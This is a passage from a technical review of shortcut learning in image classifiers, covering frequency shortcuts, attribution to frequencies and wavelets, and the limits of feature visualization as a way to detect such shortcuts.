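| ResNet-18, stylized training | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 94% | 70% | 23% |

The zebra is the clearest case. ResNet-18 recognised four in five zebras from images that kept only a twentieth of their frequencies. It also confidently labelled a person in zebra-striped clothes "zebra", and blending that photograph with one of a horse raised its confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the stripes and almost ignores the animal's shape.

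Training on stylized images removed the zebra shortcut but seems to have created a shape-based one for Siamese cats. Frequency shortcuts can therefore involve shape as well as texture.

### Enough is not the same as needed

Wang and colleagues count a class as a shortcut case when both rates are high. They reason that if the same frequencies also make the network assign pictures of other things to the class, it must have tied those frequencies to that class. But a network may also have a default answer for badly damaged pictures, which would raise both rates too. ResNet-152, for example, increasingly answered "dog" under phase noise.

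The Siamese cat result might not depend on which frequencies the filter keeps. Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on drawings, toys and other renditions of related objects. After the Siamese cat filter, the network with stylized training labelled 93% of the tabby cats and 74% of the other images as "Siamese cat". Keeping a random 5% of frequencies would be a good control. If the network still produced the "Siamese cat" label, the choice of frequencies would have little effect on the result. The zebra result, with 80% against 12%, is much harder to explain this way.

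Another difficulty is that the final step tests whether a few frequencies are enough for classification, not whether the network needs them. For the toy classifier, shape was enough but not needed. Measuring reliance on a cue would require the opposite filter, which deletes the dominant 5% of frequencies and keeps the rest.

Wang and colleagues also report that shortcuts transfer between networks. They used the maps from the ResNet-18 with stylized training to filter pictures, then showed them to a vision transformer, which recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships. The result for cats fits the claim, but the ResNet-18 itself had recognised only 6% of the container ships through that filter, so it had no such shortcut to transfer. The container ship result shows instead that one network can recognise a class from frequencies that are nearly useless to another.

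### A search across 1,000 classes

Ranking frequencies one at a time is slow, and it can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. If two frequencies carry the same information, deleting either one has little effect, so both rank low.

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) therefore searched for whole sets of frequencies. Their method divides the spectrum into large patches and draws hundreds of random combinations, each containing 60% of the patches. It filters training pictures with each combination and keeps the combinations that give the lowest loss for a class. Each later stage draws smaller patches from the combinations kept in the previous stage. After six stages, $0.6^6$ or about 5% of the frequencies remain. One full search of ImageNet took about nine days on one graphics processor, and the researchers estimate that the old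 method would have needed almost a year.

On ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 recognised 90% of oxen from the frequencies the new search found, compared with 2% from those the old ranking chose. For airliners, the figures were 88% and 8%. The earlier low scores were therefore often due to the old ranking missing a shortcut, and are not evidence that a class had none.

The researchers then searched for shortcuts in four networks trained on all of ImageNet. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes each network recognised more often than the stated rate when using only about 5% of the frequencies.

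| Network | Over 10% | Over 50% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT (compact transformer) | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Strong shortcuts are rare by this measure, although Wang and colleagues say that their search probably misses some. For ResNet-18, only the class "window screen" scores above 90%. The network recognised 66% of the full pictures but 94% of the filtered ones, which kept only 5% of the frequencies. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies mainly on those frequencies and has not learned other features of the class.

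If this were the only example, I would be more careful with it, because a picture reduced to a few frequencies tends to look like overlapping stripes, and so does a window screen.

 

The 2025 criterion uses only the true positive rate, so it doesn't measure whether the network would also classify other filtered pictures as window screens. A fine mesh is also a large part of what makes something a window screen, so calling it a "shortcut" is debatable.

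Classifying images from a few frequencies is not unusual in itself. *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution* reports that a vision transformer needs only about 4% of Fourier features to classify 80% of ImageNet samples correctly.

*Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) uses an attribution method to select features, and the method can presumably choose different ones for each picture. The search for shortcuts has a much stricter requirement, since it must find one set of features that works for a whole class.

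Frequency shortcuts don't always reduce accuracy. Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on ordinary images and on images corrupted by noise, blur or weather effects, but lower accuracy on paintings, cartoons and toys, which lack the usual textures. CCT, which had the most shortcut classes, was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ImageNet (80.6% vs. 80.1%) and more accurate on the corrupted images (57.7% vs. 48.9%).

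Wang and colleagues call frequency shortcuts an explicit cause of texture bias. Their evidence for this is weak, because they compared classes and did not remove the shortcuts through training. Classes with a distinctive texture may simply be easy to recognise both from full pictures and from a few frequencies.

### Removing the shortcut and training again

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, retrained networks without the frequencies suspected of being shortcuts. They studied tasks in which fine patterns matter more than outlines, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. ResNet-50 relied mostly on a few very low frequencies, which the researchers associate with shading and camera effects.

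Deleting these frequencies from the training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%. On tissue samples, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. On pictures with artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, it rose by up to 40%. The networks had therefore relied on these frequencies even though the higher ones were better predictors. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also found that networks relied on a less reliable cue when it was easier to extract.

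This is stronger evidence of a harmful shortcut than the 5% test, because it shows that the network does better without the cue. The measurements of reliance on single frequencies are less certain. For types of ground, deleting the lowest component from the test pictures alone lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points. But that component is the average brightness of each colour channel, and deleting it makes pictures much darker than any in the training set, so some of the loss may come from the darkness itself.

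The deletion affected large pretrained networks differently. On the ground pictures, DINOv2's accuracy rose by up to 1.5%, DINOv3's stayed about level at first, and CLIP's dropped sharply. Şirin and colleagues describe CLIP as heavily biased towards low frequencies. But their definition of a low-frequency shortcut also requires accuracy to improve after the deletion, so this result does not show that CLIP's reliance on low frequencies is a shortcut.

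### A faint grating and a heat map

All these searches test frequencies directly. An engineer with an ordinary attribution map would have a harder time, and a simple case shows why.

Take greyscale pictures of 224×224 pixels, so that $N = 50{,}176$, and add a faint grating to every picture of one class:

$$g_n = a\cos(\omega\cdot n+\varphi)$$

Here $n$ is a pixel's position, and the amplitude $a$ is 2 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that the brightness of the photographs varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 50. (In real photographs neighbouring pixels are correlated, but that doesn't affect the main point.) No single pixel says anything useful about whether the grating is there. A network can still detect it by adding up all the pixels with the right weights:

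$$z = \sum_n x_n\cos(\omega\cdot n+\varphi)$$

The grating adds $aN/2$, or about 50,000, to this score. The photograph adds a random amount with a standard deviation of $50\sqrt{N/2}$, or about 7,900. The two classes are then 6.3 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies 99.9% of pictures correctly.

A gradient map shows how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For this network, the gradient at pixel $n$ is $\cos(\omega\cdot n+\varphi)$, so the map shows equally strong stripes over the whole frame. The map is the same for every picture, with or without the grating. If the software smooths the map, as many tools do, the stripes merge into an even grey. A network that relied on a 20×20-pixel tag would produce a map that is blank except for one small square.

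Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. The products add up to the correct score, but the map is more misleading. The photograph's brightness varies far more than the grating does, so the strongest stripes fall on the brightest parts. If a white dog stands on dark grass, the map highlights the dog, and an engineer could easily conclude that the network recognises dogs.

The same gradient is easy to interpret when expressed in frequencies. The effect of strengthening one frequency is the sum of the pixel gradients, each multiplied by the value of that frequency's wave at that pixel. For this network, the sum is zero at every frequency except $\omega$, so a map of these sums has a single bright point.

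Someone who suspected a grating might spot regular stripes in the raw pixel gradients, but this would be difficult in real networks because gradient maps are noisy. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured the spectra of attribution maps for a ResNet-50 and found that gradient-based maps contain a lot of high-frequency power. It proposes filtering out the high frequencies, which would also erase the stripes of a fine grating.

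If the grating's phase varied from picture to picture, the stripes in the gradient maps of a network that measures the grating's strength at any phase would shift with it, and averaging the maps would cancel them towards zero. Averaging the magnitude of each map's component at frequency $\omega$ keeps the cue visible, because the magnitude does not depend on where the stripes fall.

### Attribution to frequencies

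Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, apply this change of coordinates to sound and heart recordings. They add two steps in front of a trained network, one that converts the signal into frequencies and one that converts it back. The network needs no retraining and its outputs stay exactly the same, but an attribution method can now stop between the two steps and assign its scores to frequencies.

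The first test used a task where the right answer was known. A small network learned to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal, with 99.9% accuracy. The attribution scores were spread almost evenly across the signal when they were assigned to points in time. When they were assigned to frequencies, 94% of the positive score fell on the correct ones, or 80% when the signals contained strong noise. Plain gradients placed much less on the correct frequencies, 51% without strong noise and 46% with it.

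The closest match to the grating is an experiment with spoken digits. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to the training recordings of "zero" and to no other digit. The resulting network classified 98% of recordings with the noise as "zero", whichever digit was spoken. For one such recording, the frequency map assigned most of the score to frequencies below 50 Hz, where the noise was. The ordinary map over time gave only a hint of the noise by highlighting the silence before and after the word. By analogy, a pixel map might hint at a grating by highlighting the empty sky it crosses.

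In a network that classifies heartbeats, the same method found a suspected shortcut that nobody had planted. For 44% of the test recordings, the method gave the highest score to the average level of the signal, which cardiologists don't use. Subtracting the average from each recording would test directly whether the network depends on it.

### Attribution to wavelets

A frequency map does not show where in the picture a pattern lies. Wavelets, which Jiang and colleagues used to measure image damage, record both coarseness and position. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compute gradients for wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. If $W$ is the wavelet transform and $z = W(x)$, the attribution for class $c$ is

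$$\left|\frac{\partial f_c(W^{-1}(z))}{\partial z}\right|$$

A more accurate version averages the gradients along a path from an empty picture to the real one. In a picture of an elephant, the result can separate the fine texture of the trunk from its contour, even though both are in the same place.

Earlier filtering experiments had shown that adversarially trained networks depend more on coarse patterns than ordinary networks do. Kasmi and colleagues checked whether wavelet attributions show the same difference. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the attributions of three adversarially trained ResNets were coarser than those of an ordinary ResNet. This supports the method's averages, but it does not show that the map for any one picture is right.

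They also report better scores on two standard tests. Insertion adds the most important features to an empty picture first and measures how quickly the class's probability rises. Deletion removes them first and measures how quickly it falls. On ImageNet, the wavelet method scored 0.447 on insertion (higher is better) and 0.049 on deletion (lower is better), compared with 0.113 on both for the corresponding pixel method. If each method adds and removes its own kind of feature, part of this gap may come from the features, because a few coarse wavelets make a blurry picture while a few scattered pixels make almost nothing. Vielhaben and colleagues warn of a similar problem when they compare time with frequency.

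Other methods mask frequencies or wavelets and measure how the output changes, which tests the effect of these components more directly but takes more computation. The method in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) must run the network on many altered copies of each picture. For time series, *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) notes that a random-masking method needs many samples and often gives noisy maps, while a faster method based on frequency bands assumes that the signal's frequencies don't change over time.

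Locating a cue more precisely in the image also makes its frequency less precise. When Vielhaben and colleagues divided their test signals into windows a tenth as long as the signal, the share of the score on the correct frequencies fell from 94% to 36%. Standard wavelets have a similar limit, because each scale covers a doubling of frequency. A wavelet map of the grating network would show even importance across the frame at about one scale, which would suggest a repeating pattern but not identify its exact frequency.

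A frequency map would be a poor way to find a small cue such as a printed tag. The tag's small size and sharp edges spread its spectrum over nearly all frequencies, so the map would scatter the tag as thoroughly as a pixel map scatters the grating. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of cue to expect would have to try several kinds of map.

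## How feature visualizations are made and what they can miss

Unlike an attribution map, which explains a given picture, a feature visualization starts from random noise. An optimizer adjusts the noise to activate one part of the network, and the resulting pattern may show what that part detects.

In principle, feature visualization is well suited to finding shortcuts. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimization separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely correlates with those causes. The photographs that most activate a "cow" unit will mostly show cows on grass, whether the unit responds to the cow or the grass. An optimized picture need not contain both. If it contains only grass, the engineer has found a shortcut without having to suspect one first.

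### Climbing the gradient

The engineer first picks a target, which can be a single unit, a channel (the same filter at every position in the picture) or the score of a class. Write $f(x)$ for the target's activation on picture $x$. The usual procedure is activation maximization, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes as a search for the picture with the highest $f(x)$. The network's weights stay fixed, and each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

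$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient ascent generally ends at a local maximum, where small changes to the image no longer raise the score but a very different image might still score higher.

To visualize a class, Olah and colleagues maximize its raw score rather than its probability. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which may not produce a picture of the class.

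In the toy classifier with an unused background, $z = 2s + 3t + 0b$, each cue can take any value from −1 to +1. The gradient is 2 for shape, 3 for texture and 0 for background, so the climb drives shape and texture to +1 and leaves the background at its random starting value. The result is a cat-shaped, cat-textured object on a random background. The picture correctly leaves out the unused background cue, which a probe would still have found in the hidden layer. But $z = 3s + 2t$ leads to the same picture, so the engineer can't tell from the picture which cue counts for more.

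On real networks, the procedure alone mostly produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why. They think one important cause is that networks skip or merge positions as their layers shrink, and that the patterns are closely related to the tiny adversarial changes that fool classifiers. Photographs don't contain these patterns, so the patterns explain little about how the network classifies photographs.

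### Constraints that make the result look like an image

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the objective as

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; f(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is large for unrealistic pictures and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so punishes fine noise.

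It also punishes fine patterns that the network really uses. Suppose a unit's activation is $a_1 + 3a_2$, where $a_1$ is the strength of a coarse grating and $a_2$ the strength of one ten times finer. If the penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, the fine grating costs about 100 times as much as an equally strong coarse one. The objective is then

$$a_1 + 3a_2 - \lambda\,(a_1^2 + 100\,a_2^2)$$

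and its maximum is at $a_1 = 1/(2\lambda)$ and $a_2 = 3/(200\lambda)$. The coarse grating comes out 33 times stronger than the fine one, although the unit is three times more sensitive to the fine one.

Random transformations have a similar effect. At every step, Olah and colleagues shift the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels, so a pattern has to activate the unit despite these changes. If a unit responds to stripes in one exact position, and the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, its average response over all shifts from −16 to +16 pixels is 3% of the unshifted response, because responses to misaligned stripes cancel responses to aligned ones. For a single wave across a 224-pixel picture, the average is 96%.

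Olah and colleagues also use a Fourier parametrization, in which the procedure adjusts frequency components instead of pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The procedure changes the numbers in $z$, $w$ scales each frequency, $\odot$ multiplies the two element by element, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into a picture. The scaling favours low frequencies, roughly as in natural photographs. With plain gradient ascent, each component of the picture grows at a rate proportional to $w^2$. If $w$ is inversely proportional to frequency, a grating ten times finer grows 100 times more slowly. Unlike a penalty, the scaling doesn't change which pictures are maxima, but it does change which one the ascent reaches. Olah and colleagues aren't sure whether it only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a constraint.

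All of these choices reduce fine detail, which is a sensible way to remove noise. But the frequency-filtering experiments showed that networks can recognise some classes, such as zebras, from a small set of frequencies that need not be low. A network may therefore use a fine pattern that is missing from the visualization.

A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generative model trained on photographs can produce. These visualizations look the most realistic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the classifier and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained mostly on photographs of cows on grass could add grass that wrongly suggests the classifier relies on it.

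Researchers still use the older constraints. *SALVE* (2025), for example, penalizes total variation and large pixel values, and applies random transformations. It visualizes features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture.

### Fixing the amplitudes

These constraints work less well on larger networks. Fel and colleagues made Fourier visualizations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer and found far more high-frequency energy in them than in photographs. Their remedy, magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), prevents the procedure from changing amplitude.

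They compute the average amplitude of every frequency over ImageNet, call it $r$, and give every visualization exactly these amplitudes. The procedure changes only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

This halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need for $\lambda$. The only random transformations left are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the picture on average.

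The resulting pictures are more recognisable to other networks. Fel and colleagues visualized classes of a ResNet and showed the results to six other classifiers, which named the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the older Fourier method. More natural pictures don't activate the class most strongly, though. In another transformer, dropping the crops and the noise from MACO's full set of constraints made the pictures less natural but raised the class score from 5.1 to 11.7.

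The fixed amplitudes have a consequence for shortcuts. Consider a unit that measures how strong one frequency is in the whole picture, wherever its stripes fall:

$$f(x) = |F(\omega)|$$

Every picture that MACO can make has the value $r(\omega)$ at this frequency, so they all produce the same activation and the gradient for every phase is zero. The phases therefore stay random, and the engineer sees a cloudy image. If the unit also responded to an outline, the visualization would show the outline and look like a success, with no sign that half of the unit's activation came from the value at this frequency.

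Feature visualization works little better on the network that detects a faint grating by adding up weighted pixels. This network responds to one frequency at one fixed phase, which gives the optimization a target. But without the random crops, MACO would align only that phase and leave about 25,000 others random. The grating would be no stronger than the same frequency is in an average photograph, so the engineer would again see a cloud.

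This argument applies only to the amplitude spectrum of the whole picture. Phases determine where each frequency is strong, so MACO can concentrate fine stripes in one region. It could therefore reveal a preference for fine stripes in a unit that receives input from only that region. Each random crop also has its own spectrum, which gives the procedure a little more freedom.

Fel and colleagues justify fixing the amplitudes with evidence that people recognise objects by phase. That is good reason to expect people to find the pictures readable, but it doesn't show that networks ignore amplitude. Fel and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that a visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal spurious features, and that it would then score worse on their own measures.

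### Different routes through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes visualizations the way it processes photographs. They first showed that people can build networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how the networks behave on natural images. Few engineers will meet such a network, so the paper's findings on an ordinary network matter more here.

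The network was Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, which Olah and colleagues had used for their own visualizations. The researchers visualized units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so it is clear what the unit should detect. They reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should activate the same earlier units as photographs of cats, such as units for paws or fur.

They picked 10 classes at random, made 10 visualizations of each, and used only validation photographs that the network classified correctly. For two pictures at a time, they took all the activations in a layer and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when both pictures rank the activations in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They did this at 138 layers and sub-layers for three kinds of pair:

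- two photographs of the same class ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), which is the similarity a good visualization could hope for
- two photographs of different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$), which is the baseline for unrelated pictures
- a photograph and a visualization of the same class ($\rho_{\text{vis}}$).

The score they plotted is

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

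For example, if the correlation were 0.40 between two cat images, 0.30 between a cat image and an airplane image, and 0.32 between a cat image and a cat visualization, the score would be 0.2.

The score stayed close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a visualization of "cat" as to a photograph of a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same result.

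Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its edges and colours. Differences in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because Olah and colleagues had described some of these layers as detecting parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

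The researchers used two other photograph collections to test whether the network processes any unusual picture differently, not just visualizations. ImageNet-V2 differs slightly from ImageNet, and NINCO contains none of its classes. In all but the last few layers, the network processed same-class photographs from these collections much more similarly than it processed visualizations and ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, though visualizations may simply be much stranger than anything in NINCO.

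The measure may make the visualizations look worse than they are, because it compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 filters at 112×112 positions. Well-formed paws in unusual places would add little to a visualization's measured similarity. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, but the subject tends to be in the middle, whereas visualizations often repeat a pattern all over the frame. Averaging each filter over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

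The check can also miss shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network in which all the training cows stand on grass and the unit responds only to grass. A visualization of realistic cows on grass would pass because it resembles the photographs, but it wouldn't show that the cow is irrelevant. The opposite error seems just as serious. A visualization of grass alone would be the most informative one possible, but it could score lower because it would look less like the cow photographs.

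### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better optimizer or a cleverer viewer could make the method reliable. In their theorem, a unit is a function $f$ that assigns every possible picture an activation between 0 and 1. They assume, in the method's favor, that the optimization works perfectly, so the viewer receives the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values.

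By their definition, a viewer understands the unit reliably if they can use this information to predict its activation on any new picture. They consider three standards: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it to within some error, or saying only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations gives an error of at most half the range. According to the theorem, for most kinds of function no method of reading the visualization can guarantee a smaller error.

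| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can predict its activation, exactly or approximately | Can tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| Its output changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it never changes direction) | No | No |
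| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The proof can use a one-dimensional image, a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the visualization shows that the activation is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. One function that fits stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs steadily to 1. Another climbs to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Tilting the flat parts slightly gives each function a single highest and lowest point and barely changes the argument. At $x = 0.5$ the two activations are 0 and 1, so any prediction based on the visualization is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

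The error extends beyond one point, since the two functions differ by 0.5 on average over the whole range. Any prediction is therefore off by at least 0.25 on average for one of them. Both functions are monotonic and consist of linear pieces, and a neural network can represent such functions exactly. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network therefore doesn't help predict its behavior between the two known points.

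More surprisingly, feature visualizations can miss a shortcut when a classifier computes a weighted sum of its cues. The toy classifiers $z = 2s + 3t$ and $z = 3s + 2t$ both reach their maximum of 5 when shape and texture are fully cat-like and their minimum of −5 when both are fully elephant-like. On a cat shape with elephant texture, the first gives −1 (elephant) and the second gives +1 (cat). Perfect visualizations of both extremes are identical for the two classifiers, so they cannot show whether shape or texture determines the output when the two conflict.

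A penalty can help in this special case. Subtracting $\lambda(s^2 + t^2)$ from the first score puts the maximum at $s = 1/\lambda$ and $t = 1.5/\lambda$, as long as these stay within the allowed range. The two cues then appear in proportion to their weights. Geirhos and colleagues also note that regularization could make weighted sums predictable. It doesn't do this for functions in general, and a penalty that treats frequencies unequally distorts the proportions, as it did for the two gratings.

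The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that a misleading alternative always exists but not that ordinary training tends to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network could easily learn their counterexamples, which are simple functions, but they don't establish how often this happens. People can use visualizations to predict some units' responses better than chance, which doesn't contradict the theorem, but they can't know in advance which units those are.

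### A dog face and a field of snow

A unit doesn't have to be malicious or complicated to mislead. Suppose a unit that contributes to the class "husky" has the activation

$$f = \max(D,\; 0.9\,S)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the picture contains a lot of snow and 0 if it doesn't. $D$ measures how well the picture matches an exaggerated dog face, with huge eyes and perfectly regular fur. An optimized picture can reach $D = 1$, but photographed dogs reach only 0.2.

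| Picture | Activation |
|---|---|
| Optimized dog face | 1.0 |
| Photograph of a husky on snow | 0.9 |
| Photograph of snow without a dog | 0.9 |
| Photograph of a husky on grass | 0.2 |
| Photograph with neither | 0 |

On photographs, the unit detects snow. Its activation stays at 0.9 when the husky is removed from the snow scene, but falls to 0.2 when the snow is removed. A perfect optimizer still returns the dog face, because that image produces a higher activation of 1.0. The engineer therefore concludes that the unit detects dogs, which is what she hoped to find.

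The visualization correctly shows what activates the unit most, but it doesn't account for how often a pattern occurs. A slightly stronger response to something that never appears in photographs therefore hides a strong response to something that appears in thousands of them. A second unit with $f = D$ would have the same maximum but an activation of 0 for snow. If an engineer uses the dog face to predict the activation for snow, her prediction will be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of the two units.

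Running the optimization several times may help. The gradient follows whichever term is larger at the time, so some runs could produce an image of snow with an activation of 0.9. But an engineer who keeps only the run with the highest activation will discard that image.

Choosing a visualization by eye can also favor the picture the viewer expects. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the picture from the run with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper recommends inspecting several runs and choosing a representative picture. This is reasonable when researchers already know what the region responds to, but an engineer who expects a husky unit to detect dogs would probably choose the dog face again.

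### Reading visualizations beside photographs

Defenders of the method can fairly reply that nobody should read a visualization on its own. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization by itself would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they checked their own interpretations against photographs.

For one of their units, the optimized picture had eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several pictures at once, with an extra term in the objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Together, the new pictures and the photographs corrected the first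 impression that the unit responds to a dog's head. Mistaking a texture for an object in this way is the kind of error that matters most for finding shortcuts.

Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other methods, including real examples. In their conference poster, they describe the best use as generating hypotheses.

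Real examples can also be ambiguous. If the ten photographs that most activate the snow unit all show huskies on snow, they seem to confirm that the unit responds to dog faces. The engineer needs photographs that separate the two cues, such as skiers on snow and huskies on grass. She is more likely to find them if she looks at examples from the whole range of activations, as Olah and colleagues suggest. She then still has to remove the snow and measure how the classifier's output changes, because a unit that responds to snow may have little influence on the final decision.

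### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent repairs to feature visualization no longer involve finding the single most activating picture. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for a picture whose hidden activations have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. The references are random photographs of a class when visualizing that class, or the patches of training photographs that most activate a hidden unit when visualizing that unit.

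The method compares two distributions by sorting each filter's activations and matching them by rank. Suppose a filter's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 in the synthetic picture and 2, 8 and 4 in the reference. The 5 is matched with the 8, the 3 with the 4, and the 1 with the 2, so the targets are 8, 2 and 4. The procedure then changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences between the activations and these targets. Because the comparison depends on how many strong responses there are, regardless of their positions, a picture with fifty dog noses no longer scores well.

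VITAL's visualizations are much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP identified the right class for 67% of VITAL's visualizations of a ResNet-50 and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. For a large vision transformer, the figures were 68% for VITAL and 4% for MACO.

VITAL would probably correct the dog-and-snow mistake, since the patches that most activate the unit show snow. But it brings back the problem that optimization was meant to solve. Most random photographs of cows contain grass, so a visualization that imitates them will tend to contain grass whether or not the network uses it. A high recognition score doesn't rule this out, because a real photograph of a cow also gets a high score but explains nothing about the network.

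Görgün and colleagues recognise the problem for hidden units, where units that respond to grass may be active alongside one that detects a bird's beak. They multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributes to the target, and match the products instead. In one example, a unit responds strongly to the background of a picture but has no relevance for a later unit that detects ears, so the weighting removes the background. This is a sensible fix, but it makes the visualization's reliability depend on the attribution method used to compute the scores.

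The results include some plausible cues. The channels most relevant to "zebra" show stripes and fur texture, which fits the frequency shortcut for zebras. The channels for "pineapple" include detectors for groups of fruit, and many training photographs of pineapples show other fruit. Görgün and colleagues call this a sign of overfitting. Removing the other fruit from photographs would test whether the classifier relies on it.

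Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why a single maximum can be so unrepresentative. In a space with many dimensions, the most probable point may look nothing like a typical sample. If every pixel is independent noise around mid-grey, the single most probable picture is plain grey, yet practically no sample looks plain grey. They propose to draw many pictures from a reweighted version of the natural ones:

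$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common a picture is among natural images, $f(x)$ is the unit's activation, $\beta$ sets how strongly activation counts, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution is the closest to natural images of all those with the same average activation.

Applied to the snow unit, the formula gives the answer that the maximum missed. Suppose 10% of natural pictures contain snow, one in a million contains the exaggerated dog face, and the rest give an activation of roughly 0. With $\beta = 5$, the weights before normalization are

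- $0.1 \times e^{4.5} \approx 9.0$ for snow
- $0.9 \times e^{0} = 0.9$ for everything else
- $10^{-6} \times e^{5} \approx 0.00015$ for the dog face.

About 91% of the samples show snow, and roughly one in 67,000 shows the dog face. The dog face becomes more common than snow only when $\beta$ exceeds about 115. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the method reduces to activation maximization.

In practice nobody knows $p(x)$, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps, and push each step towards higher activation. They tested this on 100 sparse features of DINOv3, a large network trained on images without labels. On average, their pictures activated the features almost as strongly as MACO's (16.2 against 16.5), and they scored higher on two automatic measures of image quality.

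Sampling from all natural pictures can make a shortcut easier to notice than imitating the photographs of one class. For a unit that responds only to grass, the samples would include many meadows without cows, and an engineer who looked at enough of them could notice. But the diffusion model determines what counts as natural, so its biases can affect the images, as with earlier generators. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their method may miss evidence that the network uses but that doesn't look natural. A faint artificial grating is one example, and a diffusion model trained without such gratings would be unlikely to generate one.

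The main experiments in both papers measure how recognisable or natural the pictures are, not whether the network processes them at each layer as it does photographs. VITAL should do fairly well on a test of this, since it matches activations at several layers. But the correlation that Geirhos and colleagues used depends on the positions of those activations, which VITAL ignores.

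## Tests of what people learn from feature visualizations

A feature visualization can look convincing even if the viewer learns nothing true from it. Researchers test what viewers learn by asking them to predict something about the network and comparing their answers with what the network does. In early tests, people predicted how strongly a unit responds to a picture. In later tests, researchers planted a cue in a network and asked people to identify it.

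### Choosing between two photographs

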